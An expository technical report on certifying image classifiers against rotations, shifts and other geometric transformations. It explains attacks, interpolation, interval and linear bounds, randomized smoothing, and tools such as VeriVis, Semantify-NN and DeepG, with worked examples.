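# Certified robustness of image classifiers to rotations, translations and other geometric transformations

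## Rotated images, interpolation and what a certificate says

Certified robustness to geometric transformations is a guarantee that no rotation, shift, scaling or shear within a given continuous range will change the class an image classifier assigns to a particular picture. The classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, takes a picture and returns a class such as "frog" or "truck". The subject grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Most of that research dealt with small changes to the brightness of individual pixels. Rotations and shifts are less contrived, because cameras tilt and objects seldom sit in the exact middle of the frame. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect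 the runway while an aircraft lands.

This report refers to three image datasets throughout. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet full-size photographs in 1,000 classes.

### How an undefended classifier fails

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, attacked ordinary classifiers that had no defence of any kind. For each test image their attack draws 100 random angles between -30 and 30 degrees and keeps the rotated image with the highest loss, a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer. On CIFAR-10 the accuracy fell from 91% to 26%. They ran the same attack on the other collections, and with shifts in place of rotations:

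| Images | Transformation | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation up to 30° | 99% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation up to 30° | 91% | 26% |
| ImageNet | rotation up to 30° | 76% | 56% |
| MNIST | shift up to 4 pixels | 99% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | shift up to 4 pixels | 91% | 44% |
| ImageNet | shift up to 20 pixels | 76% | 65% |

The attack comes from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), which calls it worst-of-k, where k is the number of random draws. The paper also tests a full grid of 31 angles and 25 shifts of up to 3 pixels each way, or 775 combinations. A CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 93% on unmodified images to 3% under the grid attack. Even one random rotation and shift per image, without selecting the worst, lowered accuracy to 61%.

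The network fails even when a rotation doesn't push the corners of the picture out of the frame. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in the frame, and accuracy still dropped from 92% to 7%. Training with random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under the grid attack to 59% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31% to 33% on ImageNet.

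### How a program rotates an image

Pixels sit on a square grid, and a turned grid does not line up with the original one. A program therefore works backwards. For every pixel of the new image it computes the point in the old image that the content came from, and reads off a value there. With the origin at the centre of the picture and an angle θ, the pixel at (i, j) takes its value from the point

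x = i·cos θ + j·sin θ,  y = −i·sin θ + j·cos θ.

This point usually falls between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four and gives the nearer ones more weight. Write k and l for the whole numbers just below x and y, u = x − k and v = y − l for the remainders, and p(k, l) for the brightness of the old pixel at (k, l), from 0 for black to 1 for white. Then

I(x, y) = (1−u)(1−v)·p(k, l) + u(1−v)·p(k+1, l) + (1−u)v·p(k, l+1) + uv·p(k+1, l+1).

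If one of the four lies outside the picture, the program counts it as 0.

Under a rotation of 10 degrees, the pixel at (10, 0), ten pixels from the centre, has its source point at (9.85, −1.74), so k = 9, l = −2, u = 0.85 and v = 0.26. The four weights are 0.11 for the pixel at (9, −2), 0.62 for (10, −2), 0.04 for (9, −1) and 0.22 for (10, −1). If the edge of a bright stroke runs through here and the four pixels have values of 0.9, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2, in that order, the new pixel gets 0.77. If the old pixel at (10, 0) was black, its brightness has risen from 0 to 0.77 of the full scale.

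As θ grows, the source point travels along an arc. While it stays between the same four pixels, the new brightness follows a smooth curve. When it crosses into the next square, the interpolation uses a different set of four pixels, and the curve can have a kink. Balunović, Baader and colleagues point out in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that bilinear interpolation is a polynomial of degree 2, so the pieces between the kinks are not straight lines. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such curves, one for each pixel and colour channel, and they all depend on the same angle.

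Other transformations change only the coordinate formula. A shift by (a, b) reads from (i − a, j − b), and scaling by a factor s reads from (i/s, j/s).

### Why testing angles proves nothing about the rest

A range of angles contains infinitely many values, and a test covers only finitely many of them. Correct answers at two angles don't guarantee correct answers between them. A network can be right at 4 and 6 degrees, for example, and wrong at 5. Engstrom and colleagues plotted which angles fool a network for 50 random ImageNet pictures and found wrong answers scattered among right ones.

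The measured accuracy also depends on how the tester searches for transformations that cause errors. For the CIFAR-10 classifier above, ten random draws per image reduce accuracy to 20%, and the grid of 775 reduces it to 3%. A gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts the angle and shift to raise the loss, still leaves accuracy at 63% after 200 steps because it gets stuck on small local peaks in the loss. The same kind of search works very well for changes to individual pixels, so a tester who relied on it here would have greatly overestimated this network's robustness.

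Testing can still show that a classifier is not robust on an image, since misclassifying it at one angle is enough. The accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy that a proof could establish.

### Why a certificate for pixel noise does not help

Before researchers turned to rotations, they could already prove that small pixel changes would not alter a classifier's prediction for a given image. Such a proof covers every image within some distance of the original, commonly measured as L∞ or L2. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If such a proof held for a distance large enough to include every rotated version of the image, it would cover rotations too.

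The pixel in the worked example changed by 0.77, so an L∞ certificate would need a radius of at least 0.77 to cover the rotation. But every possible image lies within 0.5 of the grey image whose pixels all have the value 0.5. A certificate of radius 0.77 around a picture of a frog would therefore force the classifier to call the grey image a frog, and one around a picture of a truck would force it to call the same image a truck, so the two certificates cannot both hold.

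The L2 distance is little better suited to rotations. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that an L2 distance of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels (the full scale) in one pixel, 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels in each of 1,000. Changing two pixels by 255 levels each exceeds that distance, and a 10-degree rotation alters nearly every pixel near an edge in the picture.

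Experiments also show that robustness to pixel noise has little to do with robustness to rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained to withstand L∞ changes on their grid of rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, such a network had 6% accuracy and an ordinary one had 3%; on MNIST, the figures were 1% and 26%. Balunović and colleagues found a similar result for MNIST shifts of up to 2 pixels. Random trials fooled an ordinary network on 52% of the images and a network trained against pixel noise on 45.5%.

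### The property to prove

Write g(θ) for the picture after a rotation by θ, and f_c for the score that the network gives to class c. The network returns the class with the highest score. If c is the correct class, the property is

for every θ in the parameter range, and every class i other than c: f_c(g(θ)) > f_i(g(θ)).

The parameter range is the set of angles, shifts or scale factors over which the certificate must hold, such as all rotations from -10 to 10 degrees. The parameter is a pair of numbers for shifts, and it has one entry per transformation for combinations such as rotation with scaling.

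A certificate applies to one image, one classifier and one interpolation method. For example, a certificate for bilinear interpolation does not cover nearest-neighbor interpolation, which copies the value of the nearest pixel. Because each certificate covers only one image, researchers repeat the proof for many test images and report how often it succeeds.

A method can also fail to find a proof that exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter distinguish exact certification, which determines whether an image is robust, from conservative certification, which either proves that it is or declines to answer, sometimes even when the image is robust. In 2019 they knew of no exact method for pixel noise that had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes). Conservative methods scale further.

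There are two main ways to get such a certificate. One is to enclose all the transformed images in a set with a simple description, then check the network on the whole set. The other is to replace the classifier with a smoothed version whose outputs change slowly enough for a general theorem to apply.

### Bounding the pixels and running a verifier

The enclosing set, called the pixel region, is a set of images that contains every transformed version of one picture and is described by bounds on each pixel. The bounds must be sound, meaning that they hold for every angle in the range. Interval bounds, the simplest kind, give each pixel a fixed minimum and maximum value. A linear relaxation gives each pixel lower and upper bounds that are linear functions of the angle, a·θ + b, so they can change with the rotation. Interval bounds are the special case a = 0. Any pixel region also contains images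 that no rotation produces, and if it contains too many of them, the proof fails on images it did not need to cover.

A network verifier, such as DeepPoly or CROWN, then carries these bounds through the network layer by layer. Most layers compute weighted sums, and the two kinds of bounds already give different results there. Suppose that over the range of angles one pixel rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and another from 0.1 to 0.7, both linearly with the angle, and that a unit in the network subtracts the second from the first. The true result is 0.1 at every angle. Interval arithmetic treats the pixels as independent, so it combines the lowest value of each with the highest value of the other and returns the range from −0.5 to 0.7. Linear bounds express both pixels in terms of the same angle, so the slopes cancel and the result is 0.1.

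The sum then passes through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If the verifier has established that the input is always positive, the bounds stay the same. If the input is always negative, the output is 0. The difficult case is an input that may have either sign, such as one between −0.5 and 0.7. Interval arithmetic then gives an output range of 0 to 0.7, while a linear verifier encloses the graph of the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the end points and is 0.58·(z + 0.5) for an input z, and the lower line is either 0 or z itself. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows 0.29. Each unit whose input may have either sign adds such slack, which grows from layer to layer. If the final lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, the property holds for the whole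 pixel region, and so for every angle in the range.

Wide parameter ranges give loose bounds. The usual remedy is to split the range into small pieces, compute a separate pixel region for each and run the verifier on every piece. The image is certified only if all pieces pass. Unlike a grid of test angles, the pieces leave no gaps, because each proof covers every angle inside its piece. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues ran DeepG, the system of Balunović and colleagues, on 100 MNIST images for rotations within 30 degrees. It certified 86 images with 6-degree pieces, taking 48 seconds per image, and 98 with 1-degree pieces, taking 211 seconds per image. Splitting takes much more computation when there are several parameters, since ten pieces per direction already make 100 squares for a two-dimensional shift. Even with very small pieces, splitting cannot certify an image that the network misclassifies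 at some angle in the range.

### Smoothing the classifier

Randomized smoothing leaves the inside of the network alone. It starts from any base classifier and builds a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the base classifier gives most often when one adds random noise to the input. In the basic version, for pixel noise, one adds an independent normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier returns the most frequent class under this noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance smaller than

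R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard normal variable lies below 1.28 with probability 0.9. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64 when pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, and 1.16 when pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01.

The proof is short when there are only two classes. Suppose the image changes by some δ of L2 length d. Among all base classifiers that return the right class with probability pA around the original image, the one that loses the most from this change has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of returning the right class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). This is the formula above with pB = 1 − pA. Every other base classifier does at least as well, so the theorem needs no assumption about the network.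 The radius can't be improved using pA and pB alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond it.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a real network, so one runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of the image and derives a lower bound on pA that holds with a chosen confidence, say 99.9%. The resulting certificate is probabilistic, whereas a verifier with sound bounds gives a deterministic one, which holds with certainty. Smoothing scales well, and in 2019 it was the only certified defence that anyone had shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet. However, it lowers clean accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right without any transformation. With σ = 0.25, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 1.0 they needed σ = 0.5, and certified 37% of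 images with a clean accuracy of 57%.

These radii are still distances in pixel values, and the rotated images lie well outside them. To certify rotations, one can add the noise to the angle instead. This works up to an interpolation error, because rotating an image twice does not give quite the same pixels as rotating it once by the sum of the two angles.

### Two ways to count success

Published results use two different percentages, often under the same name. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that are both classified correctly and proved to stay so over the whole parameter range. The certified share of correct images divides the same count by the correctly classified images only, so it is higher whenever the classifier makes mistakes. Two of the DeepG runs by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, on 100 images each, show how much can hang on this:

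| Images and range | Correct without rotation | Certified | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, within 30° (pieces of 6°) | 98 | 86 | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, within 10° (pieces of 1°) | 74 | 65 | 65.0% | 87.8% |

The two networks look equally good on the second percentage but differ by 21 points on the first, because the CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a quarter of the unrotated images.

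The original DeepG result for CIFAR-10 is reported in two ways. Balunović and colleagues exclude misclassified images and report that 87.8% of the rest are certified for rotations within 10 degrees, alongside the network's accuracy of 71.2%. Fischer and colleagues cite the same result as 62.51%, the product of those two numbers. Random trials by Balunović and colleagues fooled the network on 10.8% of the correctly classified images, leaving only 1.4% on which neither the attack nor the proof succeeded.

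## Checking every image, and interval bounds when there are too many

When a program rotates an image using nearest-neighbor interpolation, a whole range of angles produces only finitely many different images, because a rotation too small to change which pixel is closest to any source point produces the same image again. Running the classifier on every one of these images and getting the right answer each time proves that it is correct for every angle in the range.

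Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, built a tool called VeriVis on this observation. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights, so they could also run it on commercial recognition services from Google, Amazon and others. They left rotation out of those tests. Each query took half a second or more and cost a tenth of a cent, and checking one picture for rotations of up to 2 degrees takes about 95,000 queries.

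### Counting the rotated images

As the rotation angle grows, the source point of each pixel moves along a circle around the centre of the image. The pixel closest to that point changes only where the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. VeriVis computes the angle of every crossing for every pixel and sorts the angles into one list. The rotated image is the same for all angles between two neighbours on the list, so one test covers them all.

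Pei and colleagues argue that the list stays manageable because a picture with n pixels has n source points, each of which can land on at most n pixels, so the number of changes grows no faster than n². The true growth is slower. A circle meets a straight line at most twice, and a picture of w by w pixels has about 2w dividing lines, so each source point causes at most about 4w changes in a full turn. The total therefore grows like w³, which is n to the power 1.5. For rotations within 2 degrees, the reported number of angles to test rises from 95,496 for a picture 224 pixels wide to 225,552 for one 299 pixels wide. This is a factor of 2.36, close to the 2.38 expected from w³ growth and well below the 3.17 expected from n² growth.

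On a laptop with a graphics card, checking one picture for rotations within 2 degrees took 12 minutes with VGG-19, an ImageNet network. A range of 30 degrees each way would contain about 15 times as many angles, so checking it would take about three hours.

Pei and colleagues counted a violation whenever the network's answer differed from its answer on the unrotated picture. Over ten pictures, VGG-19 averaged 25,308 violations among the 95,496 angles, and the similar but slightly smaller VGG-16 averaged 8,783. Inception-v3, which takes the larger pictures, averaged 45,643 among 225,552. These networks had no special training against rotation, and turns of 2 degrees or less changed their answers at thousands of angles.

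The abstract also reports that VeriVis verified 31.7% of the test images on average. This is the mean for four changes other than rotation: median smoothing, mirror reflection, and two filters that replace each pixel with the darkest or brightest value nearby. Pei and colleagues checked these changes on 100,000 ImageNet images with a network called MobileNet, whose ordinary accuracy is 70.7%. They don't report the share of images verified for rotation.

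Listing every image becomes slow once there are two parameters. If width and height can each change independently by up to 1%, there are 244,036 images to check, and checking them on VGG-19 takes half an hour per picture. To combine transformations, VeriVis pairs every entry on one list with every entry on the other. Combining rotations within 2 degrees with shifts of up to 10 pixels would give 38 million images, which would take more than two and a half days per picture at the same speed.

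### Whole-pixel shifts

Shifts alone are much easier to check. Nearest-neighbor interpolation rounds a shift of 2.3 pixels to 2, so the number of images depends only on how many whole-pixel positions lie in the range. Pei and colleagues count 400 positions for shifts of up to 10 pixels, and VGG-19 processed the resulting images in 8.6 seconds.

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, enumerated whole-pixel shifts for smaller images. Their MNIST networks withstood shifts averaging 4.1 to 5.5 pixels, and their CIFAR-10 networks withstood shifts averaging 2.8 to 4.5 pixels. Running times ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 seconds.

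The list is also unnecessary if the network is built so that its output can't change under whole-pixel circular shifts, in which whatever leaves the picture on one side comes back in on the other. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over the whole picture. If the filter also wraps around the edges, shifting the picture shifts the layer's result by the same amount, and averaging over all positions at the end removes the effect of the shift. Ordinary networks lose this property when they shrink the picture by keeping every second row and column. For example, keeping the first and third values of the row 1, 4, 2, 3 gives 1, 2. After a circular shift by one place, the row is 3, 1, 4, 2, and the first and third values are 3, 4. A network designed for invariance instead compares the sum of the first and third values with the sum of the second and fourth, and keeps the pair with the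 larger sum. It gets 4, 3 before the shift and 3, 4 after it, which are the same up to a circular shift. With a consistent rule for ties, the network's output is the same for every circular shift of any picture, so no shifted images need to be checked.

The guarantee doesn't extend to fractional shifts or rotations. With bilinear interpolation, a half-pixel shift turns the row 0, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, which no circular shift of the first row can produce. Rotation moves pixels in the corners much further than those near the centre, and a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds differently to a tilted one. Even when a real camera's movement shifts the image by a whole pixel, new scenery enters at one side, where a circular shift would put the strip that left at the other.

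### Interval bounds for bilinear interpolation

Bilinear interpolation makes listing every image impractical for rotation as well, because the brightness of a pixel changes continuously with the angle and almost every angle gives a different image. Rounding the brightness to 256 levels would make the number of images finite again, but still very large. When a 224-pixel picture rotates from -2 to 2 degrees, a source point moves about 6 pixels on average. If neighbouring pixels differ by 20 levels, each of the 150,528 values in a colour picture changes about 120 times, which gives about 18 million images.

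The alternative is to bound all the images at once. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced the DeepPoly verifier in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. In that paper they claim the first proof that a network is robust to rotations with linear interpolation, and Fischer and colleagues also credit them with it. According to Balunović and colleagues, the method replaces the angle with an interval and carries that interval through each step of the rotation. This gives a lower and an upper bound for every pixel, which DeepPoly then carries through the network.

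The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Take the pixel at (5, 1) and all clockwise or anticlockwise turns, whichever direction makes the source point

x = 5·cos φ − sin φ,  y = 5·sin φ + cos φ,

with φ between 23 and 26 degrees. Over this range the cosine falls from 0.921 to 0.899 and the sine rises from 0.391 to 0.438. Interval arithmetic puts x between 5·0.899 − 0.438 = 4.06 and 5·0.921 − 0.391 = 4.21. It puts y between 5·0.391 + 0.899 = 2.85 and 5·0.438 + 0.921 = 3.11.

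The range for x is exact because the smallest cosine and the largest sine both occur at 26 degrees. But interval arithmetic treats sine and cosine as if they could vary independently, so its lower bound for y combines the sine at 23 degrees with the cosine at 26 degrees, and no single angle has both. The true y runs only from 2.87 to 3.09.

The box for the source point also crosses the line y = 3, so the interpolation can use either of two groups of four pixels. Suppose the six pixels in these groups have the brightness values in the table below. Each weight in the interpolation formula becomes an interval too. With u = x − 4 and v the point's height above the lower row of its group, the weight of pixel (4, 3) when y is below 3, for instance, is (1 − u)·v. Here u lies between 0.06 and 0.21 and v between 0.85 and 1, so the weight lies between 0.79·0.85 ≈ 0.67 and 0.94.

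| Pixel | Brightness | Weight if y ≤ 3 | Weight if y ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 0.2 | 0 to 0.14 | none |
| (5, 2) | 0.1 | 0 to 0.03 | none |
| (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.67 to 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.94 |
| (5, 3) | 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.21 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| (4, 4) | 0.9 | none | 0 to 0.11 |
| (5, 4) | 0.7 | none | 0 to 0.02 |

Multiplying each pixel's weight by its brightness and adding the products gives 0.57 to 0.91 for the lower group and 0.59 to 0.99 for the upper one. The bounds for the rotated pixel must cover both cases, so they are 0.57 and 0.99. The pixel actually brightens steadily from 0.68 at 23 degrees to 0.80 at 26 degrees, so the interval is almost four times as wide as it needs to be.

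Most of the excess comes from the weights. They always add up to 1, but interval arithmetic allows all four to be large at the same time. If all six pixels had a brightness of 0.8, the rotated pixel would be 0.8 at every angle, but the calculation would still give a range of 0.58 to 1.06.

Splitting narrows the bounds. For the piece from 23 to 24 degrees, the same calculation gives 0.64 to 0.79, where the true range is 0.68 to 0.74. The width has shrunk roughly in proportion to the piece, but the interval is still nearly three times as wide as the true range. Singh and colleagues use a similar refinement called trace partitioning, which computes separate bounds for each group of cases.

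Larger pictures need finer pieces. The source point of the pixel at (5, 1), which is close to the centre, moves by less than a tenth of a pixel per degree. In the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture the source point moves by 0.4 pixels per degree, and in the corner of a 224-pixel picture it moves by 2.8. Once the box is a full pixel wide in both directions, a weight can take any value from 0 to 1 and the bounds are nearly useless.

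Interval bounds certify far fewer images than linear bounds on the same pieces, but they take little computation. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) later made them fast enough on a graphics processor to use during training.

### Writing the rotation into the network

Separate intervals for the pixels ignore the fact that all the pixels depend on the same rotation angle. Semantify-NN, a framework by Mohapatra and colleagues, keeps this dependence by adding layers in front of the classifier that take the angle as input and produce the rotated image. The enlarged network maps the angle to class scores, so a verifier written for pixel noise can bound those scores over an interval of angles.

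Semantify-NN's layers give each original pixel the weight max(0, 1 − d), where d is its distance from the source point, and then divide all the weights by their sum. If the source point is a quarter of a pixel away from a pixel in both directions, that pixel gets 61% of the weight and the diagonally opposite pixel gets none. Bilinear interpolation would give them 56% and 6%. The layers also fill the area outside the picture with the values of the border pixels, not black. A certificate from Semantify-NN therefore applies to a slightly different rotation from the one in the worked example.

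Keeping the parameter helps a lot when the transformation is simple. Mohapatra and colleagues measured this for changes of hue, on a scale where 6 is once around the colour wheel. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average certified change was 0.028 with separate intervals for the pixels, 0.347 with the extra layers, and 0.974 with splitting as well.

Rotation is much harder because the verifier must also enclose between straight lines the weights that link each original pixel to each rotated one. An MNIST picture has 784 × 784 of these weights, or about 615,000. Each is 0 at most angles, but rises to as much as 1 and falls back within a narrow range. Straight lines above and below such a spike enclose mostly empty space. According to Mohapatra and colleagues, even a 2-degree range makes the bounds very loose, and usable results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 would have required about 40,000 separate pieces.

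They reduced that number with a technique they call implicit splitting. It cuts a piece into smaller parts, as ordinary splitting (which they call explicit) does, but runs the verifier only once for all of them. At each layer it computes the range of every unit's input on each part, then uses the lowest and highest values over all the parts to draw one pair of straight lines per unit. The program gets tight bounds on the spikes in the rotation layers because it evaluates them on very short intervals, and it does the computationally intensive part of the calculation only once.

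Mohapatra and colleagues tested 200 random images per network and reported the average angle up to which the certificate held. The average angle at which a grid search first found an error is an upper limit on that average. The third dataset in the table contains German traffic signs.

| Network | One run, no splitting | One run, 10 implicit parts | Pieces of 0.5°, 100 implicit parts each | Grid search |
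|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 fully connected layers | 0.63° | 2.5° | 46.2° | 51.4° |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 0.17° | 0.65° | 43.3° | 48.0° |
| CIFAR-10, 5 fully connected layers | 0.006° | 0.03° | 14.8° | 37.5° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 0.04° | 10.7° | 30.8° |
| Traffic signs, 4 fully connected layers | 0.04° | 0.21° | 31.5° | 33.4° |

Mohapatra and colleagues describe their certified angles as close to those of the grid search, which is fair for the digits and the traffic signs, but on CIFAR-10 the certified angles are less than half as large. The tests used "random targeted attacks", which normally means that only a switch to one randomly chosen wrong class counts as an error. If so, the certified angles would be smaller under the definition of robustness that rules out every wrong class.

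Both kinds of splitting are necessary. On ten MNIST images and a network with three fully connected layers, using pieces of 1 degree certified nothing without implicit parts. It certified 30 degrees on average with five parts and 50 degrees with twenty. With pieces of 3 degrees, fifteen parts gave less than 1 degree and twenty gave 30. Adding more parts eventually stopped helping.

Part of the difficulty is that the rotation layers already loosen the bounds before the classifier's first layer. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) note in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that the bounds Semantify-NN gets from its image layers are often loose.

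Mohapatra and colleagues also prove a limit that better bounds on the rotation cannot remove. If a linear verifier certifies a set of images in a single run, it also certifies every weighted average of those images, because it uses linear bounds on each layer. When two images satisfy such a bound, so does their average, and this holds through every layer to the final scores. But the average of two rotated pictures is a double exposure, not a rotated picture. Mohapatra and colleagues show two rotated versions of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. A classifier that reads all three images correctly must label the average an 8, so no single run can certify both rotations of the 3, and the verifier must handle them separately.

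## How DeepG bounds each pixel with linear functions of the angle

Interval arithmetic and Semantify-NN both split a rotation into elementary operations and bound each in turn, which loosens the bounds at every step. Balunović and colleagues avoid this with DeepG, which treats the brightness of a rotated pixel as a single function of the angle. DeepG evaluates that function at a few angles and fits one straight line below the values and another above them. It then calculates how far the function could cross each line between the sampled angles and shifts that line outward by that amount.

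In the previous section's example, all the original pixels had a brightness of 0.8, and interval arithmetic gave a range from 0.58 to 1.06. DeepG would get 0.8 from every sample and put both lines at 0.8, apart from a small tolerance.

### The line with the smallest gap

Write q(φ) for the brightness of one pixel after a rotation by φ. A line w·φ + b is a sound lower bound on a piece of the parameter range if

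w·φ + b ≤ q(φ) for every φ in the piece.

Many lines meet this condition. Balunović and colleagues want the one with the smallest average gap below the curve,

L(w, b) = (1/V) ∫ (q(φ) − (w·φ + b)) dφ,

where the integral runs over the piece and V is its length. The upper line has to stay above the curve and minimises the gap on that side. Together they enclose the curve in the smallest area that two straight lines allow.

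The formulas stay the same when there are several parameters, but φ is then a list of numbers, w holds one slope for each of them, and V is the volume of a box. DeepG handles any combination of rotation, shift, scaling and shear. It can also include a change of contrast and brightness, which multiplies each pixel by one number and adds another. DeepG bounds each pixel separately, so a computer can work on many pixels at once. A CIFAR-10 image needs 6,144 lines for every piece of the range.

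### A first line from sampled angles

No standard method finds the best line directly, because the condition covers infinitely many angles and the curve has kinks. DeepG therefore draws N random angles from the piece, replaces the integral with the average over these samples, and enforces the condition only there:

minimise (1/N) Σ (q(φᵢ) − (w·φᵢ + b)), subject to w·φᵢ + b ≤ q(φᵢ) for i = 1, …, N.

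This is a linear program because the unknowns w and b appear only in weighted sums, and ordinary software solves it exactly. The values q(φᵢ) are fixed, so minimising the average gap means making the line as high as possible at the mean of the sampled angles while keeping it below every sample.

Balunović and colleagues work through an example with a handwritten digit from MNIST. They follow the pixel at (5, 1) for angles from 0 to π/4, or 45 degrees. Neighbouring pixels are two units apart in their coordinates, so this pixel lies only about 2.5 pixels from the centre, half as far as the pixel with the same coordinates in the interval calculation. The five sampled angles are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians:

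| Angle φ | Brightness of the pixel | First line, 1.07 − 0.9φ | Final line, 0.97 − 0.9φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The brightness falls slowly at first and then quickly, so the line through the first and last values stays at or below all five. Of all the lines that do so, it is the highest at the mean sampled angle, 0.38. Its slope is (0.44 − 0.98)/(0.7 − 0.1) = −0.9 and its value at φ = 0 is 0.98 + 0.09 = 1.07, so the first line is 1.07 − 0.9φ.

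This line is not yet sound. At φ = 0 its value is 1.07, which is at least 0.07 too high because no pixel is brighter than 1. At 45 degrees its value is 0.36, while the pixel's brightness is about 0.30. Both violations lie outside the range of sampled angles, where the linear program had no constraints.

### Finding the largest violation

The violation at angle φ is f(φ) = w·φ + b − q(φ), and the line is too high wherever f is positive. To correct the line, DeepG must find the largest value of f on the whole piece. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, prove that such violation functions are generally neither convex nor smooth, so a gradient search can stop at a local peak and miss a higher one. The paper also proves that the functions have a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast their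 values can change, which makes it possible to search for the largest value with a guarantee.

Suppose that f has the value f(m) at the centre m of some box of parameters, and that its derivative in direction i never exceeds Dᵢ in size inside the box. No point of the box is further from the centre than half the box's width hᵢ in each direction. Therefore

f(κ) ≤ f(m) + ½ · (D₁h₁ + D₂h₂ + …) for every κ in the box.

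A rotation has only one parameter, the angle, so the box is an interval of angles and the sum has a single term. Evaluating the pixel at one angle is therefore enough to bound the violation over the whole interval.

In the example, D = 5.5 is valid. The source point moves along a circle with a radius of 2.5 pixels. Between 0 and 45 degrees, it moves at most 2.1 pixels per radian horizontally and 2.5 vertically. With bilinear interpolation, the brightness changes by at most 1 for each pixel of movement in either direction, because neighbouring pixels differ by at most 1, the difference between black and white. The brightness of the rotated pixel therefore changes by at most 4.6 per radian, and the slope of the line adds the remaining 0.9.

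At the centre of the full range, near φ = 0.4, the line is 0.2 below the curve. The upper bound on the violation is −0.2 + ½ · 5.5 · 0.785, or about 2, which is too loose to be useful. Cutting the range in half gives a bound of 1.0 on the left half, and another cut gives 0.54. The second term, the slack, halves with every cut and reaches 0.02 when the boxes are 0.007 radians (0.4 degrees) wide.

DeepG uses a search called branch and bound to avoid cutting the whole range this finely. It keeps a list of boxes ordered by upper bound and always divides the one with the highest bound, because the search can't end until that bound has come down. After each cut, it evaluates f at the centres of the new boxes and records the highest value found so far, v. It drops every box whose upper bound is at most v + ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance, and stops when no boxes are left. The true maximum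 then lies between v and v + ε.

DeepG computes the derivative bounds by applying the chain rule backwards through the transformation, using intervals in place of numbers. It works with the actual brightness values, so its bounds are usually smaller than the 5.5 above. These intervals are loose for the same reasons as the ones in the previous section, but here the looseness only slows the search, which continues until it reaches the tolerance.

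The derivative bounds also speed up the search in two ways. First, if they prove that f only rises or only falls along one direction of a box, the maximum lies on one side, and DeepG discards the rest. Near φ = 0 in the example, the line falls by 0.9 per radian and the pixel darkens by only about 0.1, so the violation shrinks as the angle grows. Once the bounds are tight enough to prove this, DeepG replaces the whole box with the single point φ = 0. Second, for transformations with several parameters, DeepG cuts each box along the side where the width multiplied by the derivative bound is largest, rather than the longest side.

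### Shifting the line

The last step subtracts v + ε from the intercept. In the example, the search finds v = 0.08 with a tolerance of ε = 0.02, so the intercept becomes 1.07 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.97. The final line, 0.97 − 0.9φ, lies below the curve at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees.

The lower line is also fairly far below the curve in places. At φ = 0.4, the pixel's brightness is 0.92 and the bound is 0.61. The upper line is similarly loose at the other end. For these five samples, the linear program gives 1.02 − 0.25φ before any shift, which is 0.85 at φ = 0.7, where the pixel's brightness is only 0.44. Batten and colleagues point out this weakness of single straight lines and use piecewise linear bounds instead.

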